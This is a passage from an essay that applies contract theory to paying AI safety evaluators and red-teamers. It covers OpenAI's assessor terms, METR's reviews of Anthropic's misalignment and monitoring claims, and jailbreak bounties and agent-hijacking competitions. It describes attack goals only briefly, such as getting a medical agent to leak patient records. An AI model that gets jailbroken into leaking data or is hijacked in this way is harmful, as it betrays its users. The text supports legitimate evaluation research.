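Suppose there is no scan and some evaluators need $200,000 to do the same diligent work. A $5 million bonus attracts both these evaluators and the lower-cost ones. Each lower-cost evaluator also expects to receive $200,000 and keeps $100,000 after costs.

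In the earlier two-type example, the payer reduced this kind of rent by offering the high-cost worker a smaller job. Here there is only one job, and both types do it equally well, so any contract that covers the high-cost evaluator's costs gives the low-cost one at least $100,000 in rent. The payer's only other choice is to offer $2.5 million and go without an audit if the evaluator is high-cost.

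If the two types are equally common, the larger bonus is better for the payer only when finding a flaw is worth more than $7.5 million to it. A payer that knew each evaluator's costs would hire the expensive type whenever a finding was worth more than $5 million. When a finding is worth between $5 million and $7.5 million, some audits that would be worth more than they cost do not take place.

When the scan is also available, the bonus that gets both types to work diligently is $6.67 million. The expensive type then keeps about $67,000 and the cheap type about $167,000.

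### What a null result is worth

A null result is weak evidence about effort, because a diligent evaluator reports one 96% of the time and an idle evaluator always does. A payer that was 50% sure the evaluator had been diligent should be 49% sure after one null result. The evidence builds slowly, and it takes 74 null results in a row before the chance of a diligent evaluator producing them falls below 5%.

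Yet the two null results mean very different things to anyone deciding whether to release the model. A diligent evaluator misses one existing flaw in five, so 1% of diligent audits end with an overlooked flaw. Since 96% of diligent audits end in a null result, the chance of a flaw after such a result is 1/96, or about 1%. If the evaluator idled, the chance is still 5%. A payer that thinks diligence and idling equally likely should put the chance at about 3%.

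A null result after a careful search is therefore valuable, and it is also the usual outcome. But the payer cannot buy it directly, because any payment for null results would also go to evaluators who did no work. The payer has to pay for the rare finding and hope that the evaluator searches just as carefully in the audits that find nothing.

### Evidence of the work itself

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a payer should base payment on something besides the result. Suppose the payer sees a result *x* and a signal *y*, such as a supervisor's impression, and the hidden effort is *a*. The signal is useless if the joint probability of the two splits into

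*f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*).

In that case, once the payer knows the result, the signal contains no further evidence about effort. If the probability does not split in this way, some contract that uses the signal makes both sides better off, however noisy the signal is. This is the informativeness principle, which many economists consider the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*.

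Holmstrom assumes that collecting the signal is free and that the worker dislikes risk. A worker who cared only about average income could buy the project, bear all the risk and put in the efficient amount of effort. Limited liability prevents this in the constructed audit.

In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run. If the owner could see the effort, it would pay a fixed wage for one unit of effort. If it can see only the running time, the repairman supplies half a unit under the best contract, because stronger incentives would expose him to too much risk. If the owner can also tell which part failed, it can do better by paying more when that part was outside the repairman's control. The same reasoning suggests that an audit contract should allow for days lost to faults in the developer's systems.

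In the constructed audit, suppose that the free scan is available and the payer can also read a log of the evaluator's queries to the model. The log looks busy after 90% of diligent searches and 30% of scans, whatever the result. The payer now has at least two ways to use it:

- It can pay only for findings that come with a busy log. These occur in 3.6% of diligent audits and 0.3% of scans, so the bonus is about $3.03 million, the expected pay about $109,000 and the rent about $9,000, down from $33,000.
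- It can pay about $167,000 for any report that comes with a busy log. The expected pay is $150,000 and the rent $50,000, but a diligent evaluator receives its money nine times in ten.

The first contract costs less if the evaluator doesn't mind risk. The second is probably more realistic, and it pays for careful searches that find nothing. Both depend on the log being hard to fake, which is doubtful if a script can send thousands of pointless queries. A payer could get stronger evidence by planting known flaws and checking whether the evaluator reports them.

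Holmstrom also points out that the payer can collect the signal only after a bad result, or at random. If the signal is precise and the penalty large enough, even a tiny chance of a check will make someone work. Limited liability weakens this method too, because an evaluator caught idling loses only the payment it would have received.

### The general theory

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, split the payer's problem into two steps. The payer first works out the cheapest way to induce each possible action, then chooses the action that leaves it the most after paying the worker. An earlier method checked only whether the worker could gain from small changes in effort, an approach James Mirrlees had shown is not valid in general. Grossman and Hart instead made the first step a convex program, a standard type of optimisation problem. When both sides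 care only about their average payoffs, this step becomes one linear program for each action, as Dütting and colleagues explain.

In the audit with the free scan, the cheapest contract that gets the auditor to work diligently costs $133,000 if the payer cannot tell which flaws the scan would have found. The scan alone costs almost nothing. Diligence finds a flaw in an extra 3% of audits, so the payer will choose diligence only if a finding is worth more than about $4.4 million. If the payer could see the work, the threshold would be $3.3 million.

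Roger Myerson showed in 1982 that a payer facing both hidden actions and private information loses nothing by using a simple kind of contract, in which the other side reports its private information, the payer recommends an action, and the payments make honesty and obedience worthwhile. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, considered a regulator that sees a firm's total costs but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it tries to save money. Someone who sees only an evaluator's invoice has the same problem, since a large bill may come from expensive specialists or from wasted time.

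Alon and colleagues use Myerson's result in their model of private costs per unit of effort. The evaluator first reports its cost, and this report determines its payment for each possible result. It then secretly chooses how much effort to exert. An *assignment* states how much effort the payer wants from each cost type. Their main theorem identifies the assignments that some set of payments can induce.

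The test is to look for a cheaper way of producing the same evidence. Let *λ*(*c*, *c*′, *k*) be the probability that an evaluator with true cost *c* claims to have cost *c*′ and chooses effort level *k*. Level *k* takes *γ*<sub>*k*</sub> units of effort and leads to result *j* with probability *F*<sub>*k*,*j*</sub>. The assigned level for cost *c* is *x*(*c*). The payer cannot induce the assignment if there are probabilities, adding up to one for each true cost, such that

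∑ *λ*(*c*′, *c*, *k*)*F*<sub>*k*,*j*</sub> ≥ *F*<sub>*x*(*c*),*j*</sub>

for every claimed cost *c* and result *j*, where the sum covers all true costs *c*′ and levels *k*, and

∑ *λ*(*c*, *c*′, *k*)*γ*<sub>*k*</sub>*c* < ∑ *γ*<sub>*x*(*c*)</sub>*c*.

The first condition means the payer sees the same claims and results as it would from honest, obedient evaluators, and the second means the evaluators' total costs are lower. Payments can depend only on claims and results, so total pay is unchanged and at least one type must gain by deviating. If no plan meets both conditions, suitable payments exist.

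In their earlier example, with unit costs of 1 and 4, the payer earned 11 on average by buying ten units of work from the low-cost evaluator and one from the high-cost one. Suppose the payer would prefer a uniform standard of three units from each, which gives an even chance of a result worth 10 or 30.

The payer could get three units from either type alone. A low-cost evaluator will do three units if the better result pays between 4 and 14 more than the worse one. With a smaller difference it does one unit, and with a larger difference it does ten. For a high-cost evaluator, the difference has to be between 16 and 56, so no single contract gets three units from both types.

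Offering two contracts does not help. Suppose the low-cost evaluator does ten units, the high-cost evaluator does one, and each tosses a coin to decide which cost to claim. Under either claim, the payer sees results worth 10 and 30 equally often, exactly as if both did three units. Doing three units each would cost the evaluators 3 + 12 = 15 in total, but this deviation costs them only 10 + 4 = 14. The payer therefore cannot get both evaluators to meet the uniform standard, whatever it pays.

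Under the uniform standard, a low-cost evaluator does no less work than a high-cost one. This meets Myerson's condition, so the payer could implement the standard if the work were visible. When the work is hidden, a high-cost evaluator can do less than its assignment and a low-cost one more, and their combined results look as if both had met the standard.

The condition still helps find the best contract. With ten cost types and four levels of effort, there are 1,048,576 possible assignments, but only 286 never assign more effort to a higher-cost type. A computer can test each of these with a linear program and compare the payer's profits.

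When costs can take any value in a range, the payer should act as if a unit of effort cost

*φ*(*c*) = *c* + *G*(*c*)/*g*(*c*),

where *G*(*c*) is the proportion of evaluators with costs up to *c* and *g*(*c*) the density at *c*. The second term allows for the rent that the payer has to leave to cheaper evaluators. If costs are spread evenly upward from zero, *φ*(*c*) is simply 2*c*. Alon and colleagues prove that for evenly spread costs, provided the most expensive evaluators are not worth hiring at all, the payer can induce the resulting assignment even when effort is hidden. They leave open whether this is true of other distributions.

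Suppose a finding in the constructed audit is worth $5 million and evaluators' costs of diligence are spread evenly between zero and $400,000. An audit is then worth $200,000 to the payer. If the payer knew each evaluator's cost, it would hire those with costs up to $200,000. When costs are private, it should offer a bonus of $2.5 million, which attracts only evaluators with costs up to $100,000.

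In an audit, diligent work usually produces a null result, and so does doing nothing. This violates an assumption in the model of Alon and colleagues, where an evaluator that does nothing produces a result that no other level of effort can produce, so the payer can always detect complete idleness.

### A search that may find nothing

So far the evaluator has made one decision, whether to search. In practice it can stop at any time, and the longer it searches without success, the less reason it has to go on. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study this situation in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*. In their model, a project is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Each period of work has a cost, and it has some chance of success only if the project is good.

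In an audit, a "good project" is a model with a serious flaw. Suppose a week of searching costs $25,000 and has a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw if there is one. Four weeks then cost $100,000 and raise that chance to about 80%, as before.

| Week | Chance of a flaw, if none found yet | Chance of finding one this week | Bonus that just covers the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.67% | $1.5 million |
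| 2 | 3.4% | 1.13% | $2.2 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.76% | $3.3 million |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.51% | $4.9 million |

The original bonus of $2.5 million now buys only two weeks of work, because the evaluator quits once another week is no longer worthwhile for it. In that time, it has a 56% chance of finding a flaw if one exists, instead of 80%. If it finds nothing, the chance that there is a flaw is 2.3% instead of 1%.

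If the payer offered each week's bonus from the table in turn, the evaluator would do better to idle for three weeks and work only in the fourth. Because it had not looked for a flaw, it would still think one 5% likely. With a bonus of $4.9 million, its week of work would earn an average profit of about $56,000, whereas working all four weeks would earn it nothing.

To get four weeks of work, the payer has to offer $4.9 million from the start. The expected pay is about $196,000. The work costs about $98,000 on average, because the evaluator stops early if it finds something. The ability to stop or delay therefore doubles what the payer expects to spend. In Halac and colleagues' formula, the best bonus is constant if a payment is worth the same whenever it arrives, and rises over time if both sides prefer money sooner.

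Halac and colleagues first set limited liability aside, which lets the payer recover the rent by charging the evaluator about $98,000 at the start. In another version of the same contract, the payer gives the evaluator an advance and takes money back if the search fails. If the payer can see the work, paying $25,000 for each week of searching is simpler.

Their main results concern evaluators whose skill is also private. A more skilled evaluator should not always search for longer, so the length of an audit is a poor measure of its quality. If a finding is worth $2.5 million, the evaluator in the table should search for two weeks. A more skilled evaluator that finds an existing flaw 80% of the time in a single week should stop after one week if it has found nothing, because its failure is much stronger evidence that no flaw exists.

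When both skill and effort are hidden, the payer typically stops less skilled evaluators too early. A skilled evaluator could take the contract meant for a less skilled one and be more likely to succeed, so the payer shortens that contract to make it less tempting. The payer still lets skilled evaluators search for the efficient time. If either skill or effort were observable, neither type would stop too early. With limited liability, both types earn a rent and the payer typically stops both too early.

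The average chance of success can even fall as skilled evaluators become more common, because the payer can then save more rent by scaling back the contract meant for less skilled ones. The same analysis applies if evaluators differ in cost rather than skill.

An evaluator may also learn something it does not have to report. Suppose that in the first week it finds a small failure that proves a serious flaw exists without demonstrating the flaw itself. It now has a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw each week, so a bonus of $75,000 would be enough to keep it working. If reporting the lead would cut the bonus from $4.9 million to $75,000, the evaluator will not report it.

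Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, analyses leads of this kind under limited liability. Li proves that the payer gains nothing by making payment depend on whether and when someone reports a lead. An optimal contract posts a bonus for each period in advance and pays it only for success. The bonus rises during a first stage, in which everyone searches, and then drops to a low level at which only those who already have a lead continue.

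The bonus rises during the first stage partly because a lead is worth most when it comes early. An auditor who finds one in the first week has several more weeks to search with much better odds of earning a generous bonus. That prospect motivates the auditor to work, but it fades as the stage nears its end. The US National Institutes of Health fund research in a similar way, using progress reports to decide whether a project continues but generally setting each year's amount in advance.

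More frequent leads may not help either side. If a careful search usually turns up a lead when there is a flaw, a week without one is more discouraging, so the evaluator needs more money to take that risk. The payer may respond by shortening the search.

Li's basic model assumes that the payer sees success when it happens. An evaluator that could hide a flaw it had found would wait for the bonus to rise, and the developer would keep working with a flawed model in the meantime. Li shows that, under certain conditions, the best posted bonus never rises when success is private.

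## OpenAI's outside assessors and fees that ignore the result

In the constructed audit, a flat fee produced no work because an evaluator who did nothing would still collect it. OpenAI nonetheless pays its outside assessors regardless of what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the payment terms, with excerpts from the contracts.

OpenAI uses outside assessors in three ways. Some run independent evaluations, applying their own methods to a question such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Others review OpenAI's methods instead of repeating its tests, as they did for its gpt-oss models. In expert probing, specialists try a model on tasks from their field and answer surveys about it. For GPT-5, a panel of specialists devised biological scenarios and put them to a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful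 one. They scored separately how much it would help an expert like themselves and a novice.

OpenAI offers to compensate every assessor with direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some assessors decline the offer. No payment depends on the results.

This rule still allows OpenAI to pay by the day, or only once a report or survey arrives. OpenAI can therefore pay for work it can verify, but an assessor earns nothing extra for searching carefully.

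### What the contracts let OpenAI block

Under the published excerpts, assessors may use their work in research and academic papers if the use is not commercial and reveals no confidential information without permission. They also need OpenAI's "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything an assessor produces with them. A broader clause covers all of the assessor's work product and the terms of the contract.

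OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts do not limit its review to those grounds or set a deadline for it. As worded, they would let OpenAI block an accurate finding or an assessor's disclosure of their own pay.

Another excerpt is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts researchers' non-commercial findings about model versions OpenAI has released. During those two years, findings about unreleased versions, which assessors test before a launch, still need approval.

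A right to block findings matters most when outsiders do not know that an assessment took place. In the constructed audit, 5% of models have a serious flaw and a diligent evaluator finds 80% of those flaws. Suppose a developer commissions this audit for half of its models, publishes every null result and blocks every finding. Readers who know which models were audited can infer a flaw when one of them has no published result. Readers who do not know should put the chance of a flaw in a model with no published result at only about 9%, because most such models were never audited.

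### What the model predicts

An evaluator on a flat fee can be expected to put in the least effort the payer will accept, however large the fee. The fee affects only whether the evaluator takes the job.

Credits that the evaluator can spend only on the test work differently because they lower the cost of effort. This makes no difference to an evaluator that cares only about money, but it can matter a lot to one that also cares about the answer.

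Suppose a week of searching costs $25,000, as before, and $10,000 of this is for using the model. The evaluator wants dangerous flaws to come to light, so the first week is worth $32,000 to it, and each later week is worth $5,000 less than the one before. The size of its fee doesn't affect how long it searches. It searches for two weeks without credits and four with them, because credits lower its cost to $15,000 a week and the fourth week is worth $17,000 to it. In the earlier search example, the two extra weeks raised the chance of finding an existing flaw from 56% to about 80%.

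This evaluator would work without a fee if someone else paid its staff. METR operates roughly this way. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. Since OpenAI offers payment to every assessor, METR must be one of those that decline it.

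METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" (companies meter the use of their models in tokens), which it uses for evaluations and for its research and engineering. Free tokens lower the cost of an evaluation, but they are closer to a fee when METR uses them for its other work.

Donors therefore pay for most of METR's effort. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it could put about $5 million to good use in each of its main lines of work in 2026.

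### What assessors have delivered

OpenAI lists three assessors' reports that came out after it reviewed them: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the earlier model o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. It also changed its testing method for gpt-oss after recommendations from outside reviewers. The reports and recommendations show that these assessors did some work, but OpenAI does not say how long they worked or which of them it paid.

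METR's work on Anthropic, also unpaid, gives a better view of effort. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

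Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

The review shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer without being paid a bonus for it. It is weaker evidence of effort, because criticism can take little work. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

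METR put much more work into a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

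The same access led to a disagreement with Anthropic. In the spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. It questioned a staff survey and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

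A purely selfish evaluator would have done none of this for free. The prediction of minimum effort therefore fails for METR, but METR is an imperfect test of OpenAI's arrangement because it takes no fee. An organisation that depends on fees may have less reason to do more than the contract requires. The published reports are also a poor sample of the assessors' work, because OpenAI has power over publication.

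### How a bonus can distort an evaluation

A bonus for findings gives an evaluator a reason to exaggerate. This problem does not arise in the constructed audit, under the assumption that the payer can confirm whether a flaw is real.

Suppose instead that an evaluator that finds nothing can present ambiguous behaviour as a serious flaw, and that the payer believes it 5% of the time. A diligent evaluator then collects the bonus for a real flaw in 4% of audits and for a false one in nearly 5%, so more than half of the findings that earn a bonus are false. The bonus needed to make diligence worthwhile rises only from $2.5 million to about $2.63 million, but the expected bill more than doubles, from $100,000 to about $232,000.

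An evaluator paid a flat fee earns nothing extra by exaggerating or by hiding a flaw. If the developer paid more for a clean report, the evaluator would gain money by hiding flaws.

A bonus can also draw effort away from work that nobody can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

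Their argument also applies to an evaluator that divides its time, spending *t*₁ days on known attacks and *t*₂ days searching for unfamiliar dangers. The payer can count the known attacks but can't measure the search.

1. The evaluator's cost, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total number of days. A day of one kind of work is as tiring as a day of the other.

2. The evaluator gets some satisfaction from the work, so it will do a certain number of days for a flat fee. It needs extra pay to do more.

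3. With a flat fee *F*, the evaluator does not mind how it divides those days, so it follows the payer's wishes.

4. Now add a bonus *b* for each day's worth of known attacks. The evaluator's payoff becomes *F* + *bt*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). If it moves one day from unfamiliar dangers to known attacks, its cost stays the same and its pay rises by *b*. It therefore moves every day, however small the bonus is.

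5. If the evaluation is worthless without some search for unfamiliar dangers, the payer does best with no bonus at all.

Suppose the evaluator will work ten days for a flat fee and twelve if it can earn a bonus. Its work is worth *t*₁ × *t*₂ to the payer, so the payer needs both kinds of work.

| Pay | Days on known attacks | Days on unfamiliar dangers | Value to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 5 | 5 | 25 |
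| Flat fee and bonus | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus adds two days of work but makes the evaluation worthless. This does not depend on the assessor disliking risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even for a worker who cares only about average income, at least among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a constant rate for measured performance.

The argument depends heavily on its second step. An evaluator that gets no satisfaction from the work does nothing for a flat fee, so the payer again faces the problem of the constructed audit. The first step is also too strong for many evaluators. Someone who tires of running the same attacks will keep some time for other work, so a small bonus may do more good than harm.

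Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could pay one group for each successful attack on a particular safeguard and another group a flat fee to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

### Reputation and repeat work

An evaluator that expects future audits has a reason to protect its reputation, even if each fee is fixed. Suppose an evaluator receives $150,000 for an audit that costs it $100,000 to do diligently. If it skips the work, it saves the $100,000, but there is a 10% chance that clients will find out and never hire it again. Skipping the work is then more profitable unless the evaluator expects at least 20 more audits, each with a profit of $50,000. If the chance of discovery is 50%, expecting four more audits is enough to make the work worthwhile.

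Reputation can motivate an evaluator only if the fee exceeds the cost of the work, since an evaluator that makes no profit loses nothing when its clients leave. Reputation therefore does not remove the rent that hidden effort creates. For an evaluator like METR, future donations and influence take the place of future profits.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Outside scientists could then judge which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

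Cotra also writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. This also supports a flat fee, because a contract can't tie payment to a result that nobody knows how to define.

Developers limit how far outsiders can check an evaluator's work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main conclusions are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

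### Future access as a reward

A developer can pay an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds and still reward a favorable report by inviting the evaluator back. Suppose future access is worth $1 million to an evaluator, and the chance of getting that access is 90% after a clean report but 70% after a damaging one. An evaluator that has found a serious flaw then loses $200,000 on average by reporting it.

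This penalty has little effect on whether the evaluator searches. In the constructed audit, diligence leads to a finding only 4% of the time, so the expected loss before searching is $8,000. The evaluator faces the full $200,000 once it has found something and has to decide what to write.

METR has described such pressure in its own work. In its pilot study of four AI companies, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could leave without anyone announcing it. METR says its dependence on good working relationships with companies influenced both this exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions.

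An evaluator cannot easily work without the developer's help. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 of which came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that anyone can download.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

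So far, METR has criticised Anthropic without losing access to the company. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in the spring, and a few months later Anthropic let METR staff in for the study of research speed. In October, Anthropic gave METR close to employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Six METR staff have this access, and Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

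This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which any serious criticism ends the relationship. We can learn little from it about smaller penalties, or about less prominent evaluators whom a developer could drop without attracting attention. Gyges's point about revocation still applies. A developer could weaken the incentive by committing to several rounds of access before it sees the first report.

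### What evaluators disclose about pay and effort

Readers need to know the terms of an evaluation to judge these pressures. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist of facts to publish with every evaluation. Several of the questions concern pay:

- Did the auditors receive a fixed fee, an hourly rate or something else?
- Were there rewards for finding flaws, or other performance incentives that might bias the results?
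- Had the developer paid the auditors before?
- What did non-disclosure agreements or other contract terms restrict?

The questions about effort cover the number of auditors, the time each spent, the length of the evaluation and the computing power available. The checklist also covers how the developer chose the auditors, partly to expose "opinion shopping", which means looking for an auditor who will give the desired verdict.

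Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, released between 2023 and early 2025. On each topic, a report received 0 if it gave no information, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it gave a comprehensive account. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could receive full marks for honestly stating that an evaluation had no review process.

The average score was 1.25 for explaining what was evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, conflicts of interest and pay. Only seven reports gave any information about access and resources, and only three gave any about integrity. Those three were all developers' papers about their own models, and they mostly described contracts with the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not with auditors. The seven reports from outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research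 and the UK government's AI institute, all scored zero for integrity.

Staufer and colleagues' interviewees gave practical reasons for these gaps. Writers ran short of time or thought that technical details were enough to show an evaluation's quality. One evaluator at an AI company said that time and other resources are hard to measure when the work is chaotic. There was also little outside pressure to disclose. Only 8 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in their survey called for disclosures about integrity, and only 2 called for disclosures about access and resources.

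In its study of research speed at Anthropic, METR disclosed its staffing, how long the work took, the redactions and that it was not paid. OpenAI's assessors would need OpenAI's permission to be as open about their pay.

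## Red-teaming competitions that pay for each flaw

OpenAI pays its assessors whether or not they find anything, but it has also sponsored a competition that rewarded people for breaking AI models. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge on its platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The other sponsors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

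According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), entrants attacked AI agents running on 22 models from eight companies, including several not yet public. The organisers hid the models' names. They also gave the agents simulated tools, so a successful attack did no real damage. Each of the 44 scenarios had a goal, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records, and a definition of success.

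Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers had targeted. The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per success. If an attempt took one minute on average, the entrants worked about 30,000 hours for under $6 an hour.

Many entrants probably had other motives, such as reputation or enjoyment. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites similar evidence from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. The supply of researchers there responds only weakly to the size of the reward.

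### What the prizes rewarded

The challenge had prizes for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a target. An AI system judged submissions quickly, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the UK institute.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a different prize schedule to test 12 published defences. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. More than 500 people entered the contest, which paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and prizes from $8,000 down to $250 for the top seven entrants. The entrants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none.

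If the prize goes to the first success, competitors have no reason to continue with a target once someone has broken it. Awarding it for the shortest successful prompt instead lets them compete until the deadline and lets the payer pick the winner without arguing about quality, but a short prompt is not necessarily a dangerous one.

In either contest, an entrant might gain by fooling the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule this out. Checking 62,000 successes by hand, at two minutes each, would take one person about a year.

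### Standing bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI also run ongoing programmes that pay for a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. Both focus on biological threats.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Researchers apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to the model and a set of harmful questions. Anthropic sets the reward on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion, according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in earlier rounds and later raised this to $25,000.

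In July, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological jailbreaks a continuing programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Under OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), only the first person to get answers to all five test questions with a single prompt could win the full $25,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions and a second prize of $10,000 for the first team to get answers to all of them using several prompts.

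OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for other kinds of misuse. For example, an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent has to work at least half the time to qualify. The programme excludes jailbreaks, and the announcement gives no reward sizes.

Finding ordinary software flaws can pay more than finding jailbreaks. OpenAI's separate security bounty has a maximum base reward of $100,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A researcher who can do both may therefore prefer to look for software flaws, unless jailbreaks are much easier to find.

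Neither company's page on its biological bounty lists payouts. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that in an earlier contest, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with Anthropic's system. Four teams won a total of $55,000. One passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline universal jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks. The advertised prizes for the first universal jailbreak and the first set of separate ones added up to only $30,000, so Anthropic seems to have paid the runners-up too.

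### Why a checkable result helps

These schemes avoid the problems of hidden effort and hidden costs. The payer doesn't have to monitor the work because it pays only for results, and it doesn't have to know what the work costs because anyone who finds the reward too low can stay away. For example, OpenAI could check a claim under its GPT-5.5 terms by entering the submitted prompt and seeing whether the model answered the five questions.

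The organiser can also count attempts made on its own system. An unclaimed bounty may mean only that nobody tried. Evidence of safety would be better if there had been 300,000 failed attempts, though many of them might be careless or automated.

### How much effort a prize buys

Economists often model a contest by assuming that an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose the prize is *V*, effort costs 1 per unit, one entrant supplies *e* units and its rivals supply *R* in total. Its expected profit is

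*V* × *e*/(*e* + *R*) − *e*.

The entrant adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by only 1, which happens when *VR*/(*e* + *R*)² = 1. With *n* identical entrants, *R* is (*n* − 1)*e*, so each supplies

*e* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

For a prize of $10,000, this gives:

| Entrants | Effort each | Total effort | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | $2,500 |
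| 5 | 1,600 | 8,000 | $400 |
| 10 | 900 | 9,000 | $100 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | $1 |

Adding entrants raises total effort but lowers each entrant's effort and profit. The drop in individual effort matters if a flaw takes sustained work to find. For example, if one person has to put in 1,000 units of effort to find a flaw, both entrants would find it in a competition of two, but nobody would in a competition of ten.

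Private costs change who does the work. Suppose two entrants each have a cost of $1 or $2 per unit of effort, with equal probability, and know only their own cost. Each does best by supplying 2,361 units if its cost is low and 1,181 if it is high, so total effort averages 3,542 units. If each entrant also knew the other's cost, the total would vary between 2,500 and 5,000 units but have the same average. The payer does not need to know either cost, but a low-cost entrant makes an average profit of about $3,470.

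More competition keeps entrants with high costs out of the contest. Two entrants with a known cost of $1 per unit of effort supply 5,000 units between them. A third entrant's first unit would give it a 1-in-5,000 chance of winning $10,000, which is worth $2. If that unit also costs $2, the entrant gains nothing by joining.

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models people who have private costs and decide only whether to search. If several succeed, a random draw picks the winner. Only people with costs below a threshold take part, and even an unlimited crowd may fail unless some people can search for free.

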